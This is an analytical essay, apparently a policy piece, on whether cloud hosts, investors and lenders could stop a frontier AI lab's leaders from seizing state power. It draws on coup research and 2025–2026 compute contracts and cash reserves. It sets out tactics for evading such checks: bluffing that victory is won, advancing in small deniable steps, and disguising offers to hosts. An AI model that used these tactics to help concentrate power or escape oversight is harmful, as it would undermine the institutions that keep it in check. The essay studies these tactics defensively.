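The lab's leaders would therefore want to look like winners before they had won. In *Seizing Power*, which Davidson drew on, Singh studied how military plotters do this, using data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the other officers are doing. The stronger or more popular side can lose such a game. Singh calls the plotters' bluff that the army has already joined them "making a fact". According to the Kellogg Institute, he told the New York Times that plotters say "We've already won" instead of asking for the support they need to win.

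The bluff needs a public announcement that all the officers hear at once. In *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*, Singh told GZERO Media that Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader, erred in 2019 by calling for an uprising on Twitter and by appearing with low-ranking soldiers instead of generals. A lab that applied this lesson would put its cloud providers' chief executives on stage when it announced new contracts.

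Singh's evidence is less solid than the size of his data suggests. Sutton (2016), reviewing Singh's book *Seizing Power*, pointed out that the statistical case rests on two correlations, which are that coups succeed more often when senior officers lead them and when earlier coups have succeeded. But senior officers may win simply because they command more troops. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, plotters in Ghana in 1967 controlled the message but still failed because loyal mid-level officers arrested them. The engineers who run a host's data centres might stop a rogue lab in a similar way.

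*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) cites Turkey's 2016 coup attempt as a case against Singh's account of coups. The rebels seized a major television station and broadcast that they had won, but President Erdoğan answered them through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded their tanks. Singh replied in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that plotters must also shut down the stations they are not using. A lab could hardly stop its cloud hosts from talking to each other in the same way. If it told each of four hosts that the other three had agreed to stay, one phone call between hosts could expose the lie.

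In Japan in 1936, undecided officers were beginning to think that a revolt would succeed when the emperor ordered the army to put it down. His order changed what every officer expected of the others. A government could likewise change what cloud providers expect of each other by publicly ordering them to cut off the lab, unless the lab's leaders had already won that government over.

### Promises and threats

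A lab can offer a host things that few other customers could match. It could give the host its best models before anyone else had them, which would help the host compete with its rivals. It could also give the host shares, or promise it favourable treatment under the new regime, such as government contracts or protection from confiscation.

But most of this has value only if the lab's leaders keep their word later. They have a reason to do so while they need the host's machines. Once they control the government and have their own machines, they don't need the host, and no independent court can enforce the bargain. They can switch off the host's access to the models and cancel its shares. A host that saw only a one-in-ten chance of getting its reward would want a promise worth 900 to make up for the 90 it demands. The leaders could pay in advance instead, but only with what they already had.

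Napoleon's career shows how broken promises can unite a leader's opponents. He won over several German states with gifts of territory, and he offered Russia new conquests after defeating it in 1807. But he then attacked allies and neutral countries, and Schweller argues that the coalition that defeated him would never have formed if he hadn't. Those states had years to learn that they couldn't trust him, whereas a lab's partners might not find this out about the lab until after the seizure, when they could no longer do anything about it.

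However, doubts about whether the lab will keep its promises matter only to a host that thinks its own decision will determine whether the lab wins. A host that expects the lab to win without it will stay even if the lab offers it nothing, so a worthless promise does not hurt the lab's chances.

Suppose the leaders threaten that any host that leaves will lose another 50 if the seizure succeeds. A host that knows it is pivotal can ignore this, because its departure prevents the seizure. The threat is serious for hosts that are unsure what the others will do, because it raises the tipping point from about 20% to about 48%. It may also be easier to believe than the promise, because new rulers would profit from confiscating a disloyal company's data centres but would have to spend money to reward a loyal one. But they would also profit from confiscating the loyal company's data centres, and a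 host that expects to lose everything either way has less reason to stay.

### Steps too small to answer

The lab's leaders could move towards a coup in steps that each have an innocent explanation, so the hosts might never face a clear decision about whether to withdraw. The leaders could begin by keeping the newest model inside the company and calling it a safety measure. Some months later they could limit its use to a few trusted staff, then win a contract to run it on government networks, and then take over the monitoring of those networks from outside contractors.

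Suppose a pivotal host would leave once its suspicion reached 10%. If the steps raise its suspicion from 2% to 4% and then to 7%, it stays, and the lab may no longer need it by the time it would leave. Slightly above 10%, a small payment would still keep the host. At 12% it would accept 2, while a host certain that the lab was rogue would want 90. While its hosts stay, the lab could also sign up extra capacity, so that all four hosts would have to leave to stop it, instead of three.

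A suspicious host can always decide to wait another month and leave only if things get worse. Waiting would be sensible if the host knew how much time it had, but only the lab's leaders might know that. Also, unless the hosts had agreed on a trigger beforehand, no single step stands out as the point when they would all expect each other to act.

Schweller reports a dispute about the 1930s, the usual historical example. Robert Kaufman thought that Hitler had given ample warning and that domestic politics slowed the democracies' response. Walt answered that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies reacted vigorously after March 1939. If Walt is right, an aggressor that moves in small steps avoids a strong response until one step makes its intentions clear, though by then it may have become much stronger.

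Going slowly also has drawbacks for the plotters. More employees see what is happening, and people can connect facts that meant little separately. A lab that hides its aim also can't use Singh's method, because announcing that it has won would reveal the aim.

### Offers that give the plan away

An open attempt to buy a host's loyalty could backfire by making the host more suspicious. Suppose a host thinks a seizure is 5% likely, and the lab then offers it a large block of shares for promising never to suspend service. If eight in ten rogue labs would make such an offer but only one in ten innocent labs would, the host should raise its estimate to about 30%. It would have stayed for nothing before the offer, but if it is pivotal, it now wants about 20 to stay.

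Each host the lab approaches could also inform the authorities or the press. If each has a one-in-five chance of doing so, the lab runs a 36% risk of exposure by approaching two hosts and a 59% risk by approaching all four. Exposure would give the hosts a public signal to act on, which might start a run. This risk is a good reason to doubt that a lab could simply auction places in its coup.

Rasmusen and colleagues noticed an opposing effect. A seller gains nothing from an offer that fails, so a customer may infer from the offer that the seller expects to succeed. A host could likewise conclude from the lab's offer that the lab is rogue and that its leaders expect to succeed. The first conclusion matters more to a host that knows it can stop them, and the second to one that doubts it can.

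The leaders would do best to make offers that look ordinary. Innocent labs also renew contracts early, pay in advance and give suppliers shares. If seven in ten innocent labs and eight in ten rogue ones would offer a certain deal, the offer raises a host's suspicion from 5% to less than 6%. But a contract can't promise favours from a future government or pay many times the market price and still look ordinary. An ordinary offer might keep a host that has doubts about the evidence or about the other hosts, but it probably wouldn't keep one that was sure of the plot and knew that leaving would end it.

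## Competition among cloud providers for frontier-lab contracts

Frontier labs already have large contracts, advance payments and share deals with their cloud providers, and these arrangements look ordinary. The providers competing hard for this business have included the hyperscalers, which run the largest cloud data centres (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle), and newer hosts such as SpaceX. The contracts and the amount of spare computing capacity determine what a provider would lose by leaving and how easily another could replace it.

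### How OpenAI came to have several hosts

Until 2025, Microsoft could probably have stopped OpenAI by itself. It had invested in the lab since 2019 and was its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would have had almost nothing to run its models on if Microsoft had shut off the servers. A series of deals ended that dependence.

| Date | What changed | Who lost | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI may buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declines to supply it | Microsoft, which gives up exclusive hosting for a right of first refusal | Oracle, a partner in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project |
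| June to September 2025 | OpenAI adds Google as a host and signs a far larger contract with Oracle | Microsoft, which no longer hosts all the lab's growth | Google and Oracle |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reorganises its ownership and Microsoft receives about 27% of the company | Microsoft, which gives up its right of first refusal | All rival hosts, though OpenAI also promises to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
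| November 2025 | OpenAI signs a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Nobody, since Microsoft's right had already gone | Amazon |
| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud | Microsoft, which gives up exclusive resale of OpenAI's models to developers | Amazon and other clouds |

Under a right of first refusal, OpenAI had to offer new business to Microsoft before anyone else. Oracle gained the most from Microsoft's retreat. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) describes Oracle's partnership with OpenAI as worth $300 billion over five years. In February 2026 Amazon enlarged its contract with OpenAI by $100 billion and agreed to invest up to $50 billion in the company. Under the April 2026 terms, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products normally launch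 on Microsoft's cloud first.

At each step a competitor was ready to take business that Microsoft had passed up or could no longer claim. A competitor replacing a provider that had withdrawn from a rogue lab would look much the same from outside. But Microsoft had agreed to the changes and kept much of the work, and nobody was asking Oracle or Amazon to stay away for the sake of the country, so their eagerness shows how cloud providers behave when only money is involved.

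The deals also made Microsoft's choice less decisive. When it was the only host, its choice was certain to be pivotal, and it had no other provider to wait for. Now Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google would each have to guess what the others would do.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic divided its business among cloud providers earlier. In October 2025 Google agreed to supply it with up to a million of its TPU AI chips, though Observer reported that Anthropic still called Amazon its "primary training partner". A month later, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud. SpaceX joined these suppliers in May 2026. The deals reduced Amazon's share of a fast-growing account but did not end any exclusive right.

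On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the company's cloud commitments at $475 billion or more. At least $389.9 billion of that is committed to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX.

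The smaller figure is less firm than "at least" suggests. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists minimums of $114.5 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, a total of $269.4 billion. The other $120.5 billion is the most that Anthropic might pay SpaceX, under agreements that either side will soon be able to cancel.

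Other published totals are higher because they include other items. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report, used an earlier draft of the prospectus and included leases of chips from Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* gives a total from the updated prospectus for commitments through 2045.

The share of the lab's computing that each partner supplies is a better guide than these totals to which partners could stop it. Anthropic doesn't publish those shares, but Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost it about $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. The rough shares below spread each deal over its term and count SpaceX at its full monthly rate.

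| Supplier | Estimated yearly payment | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $37 billion | 36% |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | $32 billion | 31% |
| Google | $16 billion | 15% |
| Amazon | $11 billion | 11% |
| Microsoft | $7 billion | 7% |

Suppose computing capacity were divided in the same way and a lab in this position needed 60% of it, as in the four-host example. No supplier could stop the lab alone, but SpaceX and any one of the others could stop it together. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the three that most people would think of first, withdrew together, they would remove only a third of the capacity, so the lab would keep operating.

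This calculation is rough because the Google, Amazon and Microsoft figures are minimums, the SpaceX figure assumes full delivery, and much of the capacity doesn't exist yet. It also leaves out smaller hosts such as Nscale and Lambda. Still, it suggests that a withdrawal could depend heavily on SpaceX, a newcomer whose owner often changes his mind.

Anthropic has also made its cloud providers easier to replace. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes software that distributes Anthropic's work across Amazon's chips, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD. A lab that can move its work between types of chip has more providers to choose from when one withdraws.

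### What take-or-pay does to each side

Most of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that the buyer owes the full amount it committed to even if it uses less capacity. CNA quotes Anthropic's description of its Google contract: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." About 80% of the $518 billion in the earlier draft was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

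A take-or-pay clause stops the lab from leaving the contract, but it doesn't determine whether the host may leave. It also makes the contract more valuable to the host, which would give up a nearly guaranteed income by leaving, since the payments don't depend on how much capacity the lab uses.

The host could also lose the lab's guaranteed payments in a way that helps the lab. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic can escape its commitments to Amazon and Google if the host commits a material (serious) breach of the contract and doesn't fix it. Cutting off service without a contractual reason would presumably be such a breach. The lab could then stop paying, spend the money on a replacement and perhaps sue for damages. A host that acted on early and disputed reports would have to expect these consequences.

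The hosts therefore need their own right to suspend or terminate. Reports of Anthropic's prospectus describe few such rights. SpaceX can give notice to terminate once the initial periods end. Lambda and Anthropic can each cancel most of their contract if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its data centre in time. The parties to the Broadcom leases can cancel only after a default. The reports give the terms on which Anthropic may leave Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not the terms on which those companies may end their contracts with Anthropic.

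Cloud companies usually reserve the right to suspend customers. Amazon's public customer agreement lets it suspend an account immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. Contracts worth $100 billion are negotiated individually, and their terms may be stricter or looser. If a lab's contract contained a similar clause, a provider that found the lab using its servers to attack military networks could suspend the lab within hours without breaching the contract.

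But the clause would mainly help the host whose machines the plotters were using. A lab with five hosts could run the attack on one and keep its ordinary business on the other four, whose records would show nothing wrong. Those four might want to stop the lab but have no clear contractual ground for doing so. Leased chips are a further difficulty, because a cloud provider can block a customer remotely, but a company that has leased out chips would probably have to retrieve them from a building that somebody else controls.

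### The SpaceX agreement

Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026, for a total of nearly $45 billion. The payments were for capacity in two Memphis data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX disclosed these terms in its prospectus, in a passage reproduced in Willison (2026).

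Musk's description of a 180-day lease seemed to contradict this. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reconciles the two accounts by explaining that an initial three months followed by 90 days' notice makes a minimum of about six months. Anthropic would pay for the longer term if nobody cancelled. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026), Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short commitment.

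Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended agreements between May and October, raising the deal's possible total to $120.5 billion. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither side can now cancel during the agreements' initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice.

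If SpaceX gave notice on the first possible day, the agreements would end in late April and late June 2027. A SpaceX executive who learned of a plot in late November 2026 would therefore have to wait five months for the first to end and seven for the second, unless the agreements allowed earlier termination.

Musk claims a right to reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but neither company's prospectus is known to contain it. The passage on the deal from SpaceX's prospectus gives the price, term and notice period but no condition about harm, and Tom's Hardware's summary of Anthropic's S-1 lists only the right to cancel on notice. A prospectus needn't list every ground for suspension, so the full contract might still include the right Musk claims.

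*SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, quotes a letter of 29 May in which staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing the agreement. The rule they cited requires a company to publish an ordinary business contract if the company depends substantially on it.

Willison called the condition a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. If SpaceX invoked it, the other hosts couldn't easily tell whether SpaceX had found evidence of a plot or had received a better offer.

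### What each host would lose by leaving

In the four-host example, every host lost the same amount by leaving. Real hosts differ greatly in how much they depend on a lab, whether they own part of it, and whether they sell a competing model.

| Host | Main lab contracts | Investment in the labs | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion from OpenAI | No large stake known | None at the frontier |
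| Microsoft | $250 billion from OpenAI, at least $44.9 billion from Anthropic | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; up to $5 billion in Anthropic | MAI |
| Amazon | $138 billion from OpenAI, at least $110 billion from Anthropic | Up to $50 billion in OpenAI; $13 billion in Anthropic and up to $20 billion more | Nova |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion from Anthropic | About $3 billion in Anthropic by October 2025, with more promised since | Gemini |
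| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic | No large stake known | Grok |

Oracle would find it hardest to leave. Its OpenAI contract averages $60 billion a year, more than its total revenue of $57 billion in the financial year that ended in May 2025. Oracle reported a $523 billion backlog of signed business at the end of November 2025, well over half of it from OpenAI. It already had more than $100 billion of debt, and in February 2026 it announced plans to raise another $45 billion to $50 billion that year, in debt and shares, to build for OpenAI and other customers. Oracle must pay interest on its debt whether or not OpenAI remains a customer. It also has no leading model of its own to attract OpenAI's users if the lab collapsed.

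Debt could instead push Oracle to withdraw if Oracle came to doubt that OpenAI would pay. Like a creditor in a bank run, it would then have a reason to get out before others did. A lab could keep Oracle just by paying its bills on time.

Microsoft is exposed to OpenAI on a similar scale but is far richer. It reported a backlog of $625 billion at the end of 2025, about 45% of it from OpenAI. Losing that would severely hurt its share price, but Microsoft would still have a large software business. Amazon and Google have less at stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year, and Amazon's cloud division had sales of about $129 billion in 2025. Its minimum payments to Google average $16 billion a year, and Google's parent had revenue of more than $400 billion.

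SpaceX's position is closer to Oracle's. A customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the two companies' combined share at more than half. The rent is also unusually profitable. An analyst told Roytburg that SpaceX would keep more than $2.5 billion in cash from the original lease's $3 billion to $4 billion a year, because it had already paid for the data centre. If the machines stood idle, SpaceX would lose nearly all of the rent and save little apart from electricity.

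Owning shares in the lab makes a successful departure less attractive to a host, but it doesn't add to the loss from a futile one. A host that leaves loses its contract whether or not the others follow, while its shares lose their value if the lab fails, even if the host stayed to the end. If each host in the four-host example would lose 100 from a seizure, but 30 on its shares if the lab failed, each would gain only 70 by stopping the lab. The tipping point would then rise from about 20% to about 25%.

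The cloud providers Google and Amazon cannot use their Anthropic shares to remove the company's leaders. The newsletter thezvi, which reviewed the S-1 in detail, reports that both will hold non-voting shares, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

Broadcom could lose money if Anthropic fails. According to UA.News, a new company will borrow money to buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment will be sold, and Broadcom will cover any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the amount outstanding. For example, if $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would owe $2.25 billion. Its liability could reach about $43 billion, which gives it a strong reason to want Anthropic to stay solvent.

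A cloud provider with a competing model loses less money by withdrawing from a lab. If Anthropic shut down, some of its customers would switch to Google's Gemini, and Google would recover part of the cloud revenue it had lost. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, suppliers, customers and competitors, with incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own. This is ordinarily a danger to the lab, but it might be useful during an attempted coup, because a rival has less reason to protect the lab. It also makes the rival's accusations less credible. Oracle would have good reason to discount an accusation against OpenAI from Google, and would take one from Microsoft more seriously, because Microsoft would lose tens of billions of dollars if people believed it.

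### What a shortage of capacity changes

A cloud provider's loss from dropping a lab also depends on how quickly it can find another customer. When computing capacity is short, withdrawal is easier because other labs are waiting for machines and competing providers have little capacity to offer the abandoned lab. When capacity is plentiful, the provider that withdraws is left with idle machines, while its competitors have spare machines they are eager to rent out.

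In the four-host example, each host loses 100 from a successful seizure, and the lab needs 60 of its 100 units. Suppose that in a shortage, leaving costs a host only 2 because it can quickly rent the capacity to someone else, and that nobody can replace what the lab loses, so two departures are enough. Suppose that in a glut, leaving costs 20 and any one remaining host could replace the other three, so all four must leave.

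| Condition | Cost of leaving | Departures needed | Chance of each other host leaving that makes it worthwhile to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 2 | 2 | Between 0.7% and 91% |
| Glut | 20 | 4 | Above 58% |

The gap between the two is wider than in the earlier comparison, because the ease of reletting also changes the cost of leaving.

The argument holds only if the machines suit another tenant, though. Nvidia's chips can run almost any lab's models, but Google's TPUs are harder to lease again because fewer customers use them, an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA said, according to UA.News. A host with TPUs built for one lab might be left with unused machines even during a general shortage.

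A shortage also doesn't prevent a rich lab from outbidding others. It makes capacity expensive, and a host could break its promises to smaller customers to make room. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. A lab with that much money could fund a plot that needed only a few months. Even if it paid three times SpaceX's full monthly rate for replacement capacity, its money would last nearly 16 months, leaving aside its other bills.

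Reletting can also return capacity to the rogue lab indirectly. Suppose one host drops the rogue lab and rents the same machines to a second lab. The second lab now needs less from its old host, which can rent the surplus to the rogue lab. The rogue lab has then lost only time. Take-or-pay contracts help the withdrawal by making this swap less likely. If the second lab must pay its old host for years regardless of how much it uses, it has little reason to move out and free the capacity, though it could still sublet if its contract allows.

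The most likely source of computing capacity at short notice is a company that built a data centre for a model few people use. SpaceX was in that position. According to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, Colossus ran at less than half its capacity during 2025. In May 2026, when Anthropic desperately needed computing capacity, SpaceX leased it the whole of Colossus 1 in a single deal. A rogue lab whose cloud providers had begun to withdraw would look for another company with spare capacity, and might find one even in a severe shortage.

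### Capacity in late 2026

Most signs suggest that computing capacity was short in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic said in its S-1 that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. When demand exceeds the capacity it has reserved, it buys more at short notice, usually at a higher price per unit.

A company asking investors to fund enormous purchases has an obvious reason to make such claims, but its conduct supports them. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google couldn't bring capacity online fast enough for Anthropic in the spring, and that Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits as soon as it had signed with SpaceX. A shortage of machines had evidently been limiting how much customers could use.

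SpaceX has also acted as if demand for its capacity is strong. In November an unconfirmed note of a meeting with analysts suggested that Anthropic would not keep its lease beyond the middle of 2027. Clubic's *Anthropic pourrait abandonner rapidement son partenariat avec SpaceX* reports that Musk replied that SpaceX would be delighted to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite. A supplier would say that during a negotiation in any market, but SpaceX already had Google as a second large customer, at $920 million a month from October, and had signed up another lab, Reflection AI.

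The investor Chamath Palihapitiya drew a harsher conclusion from the same shortage, arguing in Teslarati's *SpaceX’s Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it* that if supply tightened further, SpaceX could cancel the deal and offer Anthropic the machines back at two or three times the price. Threatening to cancel would be much more profitable for a provider than withdrawing, because a provider that withdrew would give up the higher price. A shortage therefore lowers the cost of dropping a customer only if that customer refuses to pay more.

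Nobody could quickly build enough new capacity to help a lab that lost its hosts. Musk says that SpaceX can open a data centre in eight or nine months and that its competitors need two and a half years. Even on his figures, the lab would have to rely on existing machines for most of a year.

The shortage may not last. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September 2026, and that Musk would be surprised if it added less than 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027. More of Anthropic's leased chips also arrive in 2027. Demand might absorb all the new capacity. Musk said in November that Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX alone, though it had signed no contract for them. He has also conceded that computing could become "plentiful and cheap", in which case SpaceX's revenue would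 fall. A host that had borrowed to build for one lab would then be much less willing to lose that lab, and its competitors would have more unused machines to offer.

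## Whether investors and customers would leave together

A lab that kept its cloud providers would still have to pay them. Its money comes from investors, lenders and customers, and if enough of them stopped providing it, the lab would run short of cash and then of computing capacity. How soon that happened would depend on how much cash the lab already had.

An investor that has already bought shares from the lab can't demand its money back. It can only sell the shares to somebody else, which doesn't take any money from the lab. It has more power over money it has promised but not yet paid, and over future funding rounds. Lenders can sometimes do more, because loan contracts often let them demand early repayment if the borrower breaks certain conditions. But those conditions may not cover a lab that is plotting a coup and still paying its interest on time.

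### What happens when some investors sell

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond to an organisation they object to. "Exit" means leaving it, and "voice" means staying and trying to change it. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares how well the two work against companies that do harm. In its model, exit means selling shares (divestment) or boycotting products, and voice means voting as a shareholder.

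In the model, many companies pollute, and each can clean up at a cost of d. Some investors care enough about other people to sell their shares in any company that doesn't. The sales push down share prices, which gives managers who want a high share price a reason to clean up. But lower prices also attract investors who don't mind the pollution, and their buying limits the fall. If a fraction μ of investors divests, the value of each company drops by only μd. For example, if cleaning up costs $19 million and a fifth of investors divest, each company loses $3.8 million in value. Fewer than a fifth of the companies then clean up, and possibly none.

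The $19 million figure comes from a real case. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have spent about that much to burn a toxic substance. It released the substance into the Ohio River instead, at a cost to society of about $350 million. An investor with $500,000 spread across today's American stock market would lose about 19 cents if a company like DuPont spent that $19 million. A shareholder vote to burn the substance would have succeeded if most shareholders had been willing to give up 19 cents for a gain to society of $331 million. Divestment requires much more generous investors. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would divest unless some investors valued a dollar's benefit to strangers at 4 cents or more.

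Broccardo and colleagues also consider investors who divest from a single company, which is closer to the case of a rogue lab. The investors who object sell their shares to those who don't and buy an equal amount of other companies' shares from them, so the company's share price doesn't change.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate how much divestment in the stock market raises a company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand for funding it. The effect depends on how much money the divestors control, how many companies they avoid, and how closely the shares of those companies move with the rest of the market. Socially conscious investors held less than 2% of American stock market wealth, and the shares they avoided were such close substitutes for other shares that the remaining investors needed hardly any extra return to buy them instead.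 Divestment therefore raised the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 of a percentage point), or $440,000 a year on $10 billion of funding. They estimate that socially conscious investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

Other research has found larger effects. Advisor Perspectives' *the dubious financial impact of impact investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study in which companies with clearly worse environmental and social ratings had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher, which suggests that they pay more for capital. That is about 1.6 percentage points a year, or roughly $310 million on $20 billion of funding, which a frontier lab could easily afford. Broccardo and colleagues also cite a review finding that exit has little lasting effect on the prices of listed shares but can affect valuations in other kinds of investment. OpenAI,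 which is still privately owned, may therefore be more exposed than Anthropic, which has been publicly traded since November 2026.

These studies mostly concern investors who dislike what a company does but expect it to stay profitable. A credible report of a coup would also alarm investors who care only about money, because they would expect prosecutions and lost customers. They would buy the shares only at a much lower price. A collapse in the price would make new shares hard to sell and would hurt employees who own some, but it wouldn't reduce the lab's cash. It also wouldn't influence the lab's leaders in the way the model assumes, because the share price isn't the main concern of people trying to take over a country.

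The campaign against apartheid in South Africa was the best-known test of divestment. American universities, churches and public pension funds sold shares in companies that did business there. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found that the pressure and companies' departures from the country had little discernible effect on the value of companies with South African operations or on South Africa's financial markets. In their view, the campaign had mainly moved shares and operations to owners who cared less about apartheid.

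Lenders did far more damage. In the summer of 1985 Chase Manhattan, an American bank, stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, to protect its money rather than to end apartheid. Other banks followed, much like depositors in a run, and by early September the government had suspended repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. South Africa was vulnerable because it had to keep renewing its debts. Banks could hurt a lab in the same way only if the lab also depended on new funding.

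Broccardo and colleagues conclude that voice works better than exit when most investors care even slightly about others, but investors need votes to use it. Amazon and Google have almost no votes at Anthropic, and the founders can outvote the other shareholders on ordinary matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one independent check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. But thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

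### How long the money would last

By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments. Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Anthropic itself raised about $79.4 billion in its initial public offering (IPO) in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Adding these sums to its June reserves gives about $237 billion.

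Some people tried to discourage Anthropic's share sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* describes an open letter that accused the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power" and a protest outside its headquarters in the same week. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that investors still paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 the company had aimed for. The letter contained nothing like proof of a coup, so the sale can't show how investors would respond to such proof. The sale does fit Berk and van Binsbergen's view that refusing to fund a profitable project rarely stops it, because plenty of other investors will step in.

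OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) reported in December that it was still trying to complete a reduced $20 billion funding round and had given investors more time. OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, about 80% above its earlier forecast, and $40 billion more in 2027. Even so, the investors' hesitation doesn't threaten its survival. DonanımHaber's *Tahminin yüzde 80 üzerinde* (2026), a Turkish report, says that OpenAI had raised about $15 billion of the $20 billion and held more than $100 billion in cash in the third quarter.

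The table shows roughly how long each lab could pay its bills if investors stopped funding it, and if customers stopped paying as well.

| Lab | Money available | If only new investment stops | If revenue stops too |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over $100 billion | About 2.5 years | About 8 months |
| Anthropic | About $237 billion | No limit at recent rates | About 2 years |

OpenAI expects about $105 billion in revenue and a $40 billion cash shortfall in 2027, so it plans to spend roughly $145 billion. Without revenue, $100 billion would cover about eight months of that spending. Anthropic's operations brought in about $2.6 billion more cash than they used in the third quarter of 2026, according to DonanımHaber, so it didn't need new investors to pay its running costs. Its five largest computing deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. If its revenue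 stopped, those deals alone would use up its money in a little over two years, and staff and other costs would shorten that.

These estimates are rough, and the figure for OpenAI's reserve is especially uncertain because it comes from a single secondary report. A rogue lab could also last longer by cutting everything its plan didn't need, or run out of money sooner if lenders demanded repayment and hosts demanded payment in advance. But if only investors withdrew, the lab's money would last too long for this to stop an attempt that took months. Even OpenAI, which relies more on outside money, could probably continue for more than a year. Investors' withdrawal would make a real difference only if customers left at about the same time.

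### Five days in November 2023

Investors in a frontier lab have acted together quickly before. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the business, so investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and was then its exclusive cloud provider, but it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was removed as chairman of the board and resigned the same day.

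Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors, including the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed the board to take Altman back, and they had money to withhold. Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, and that a large part of the investment was cloud computing credits rather than cash. Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the deal fell through, many employees would lose the chance to become rich.

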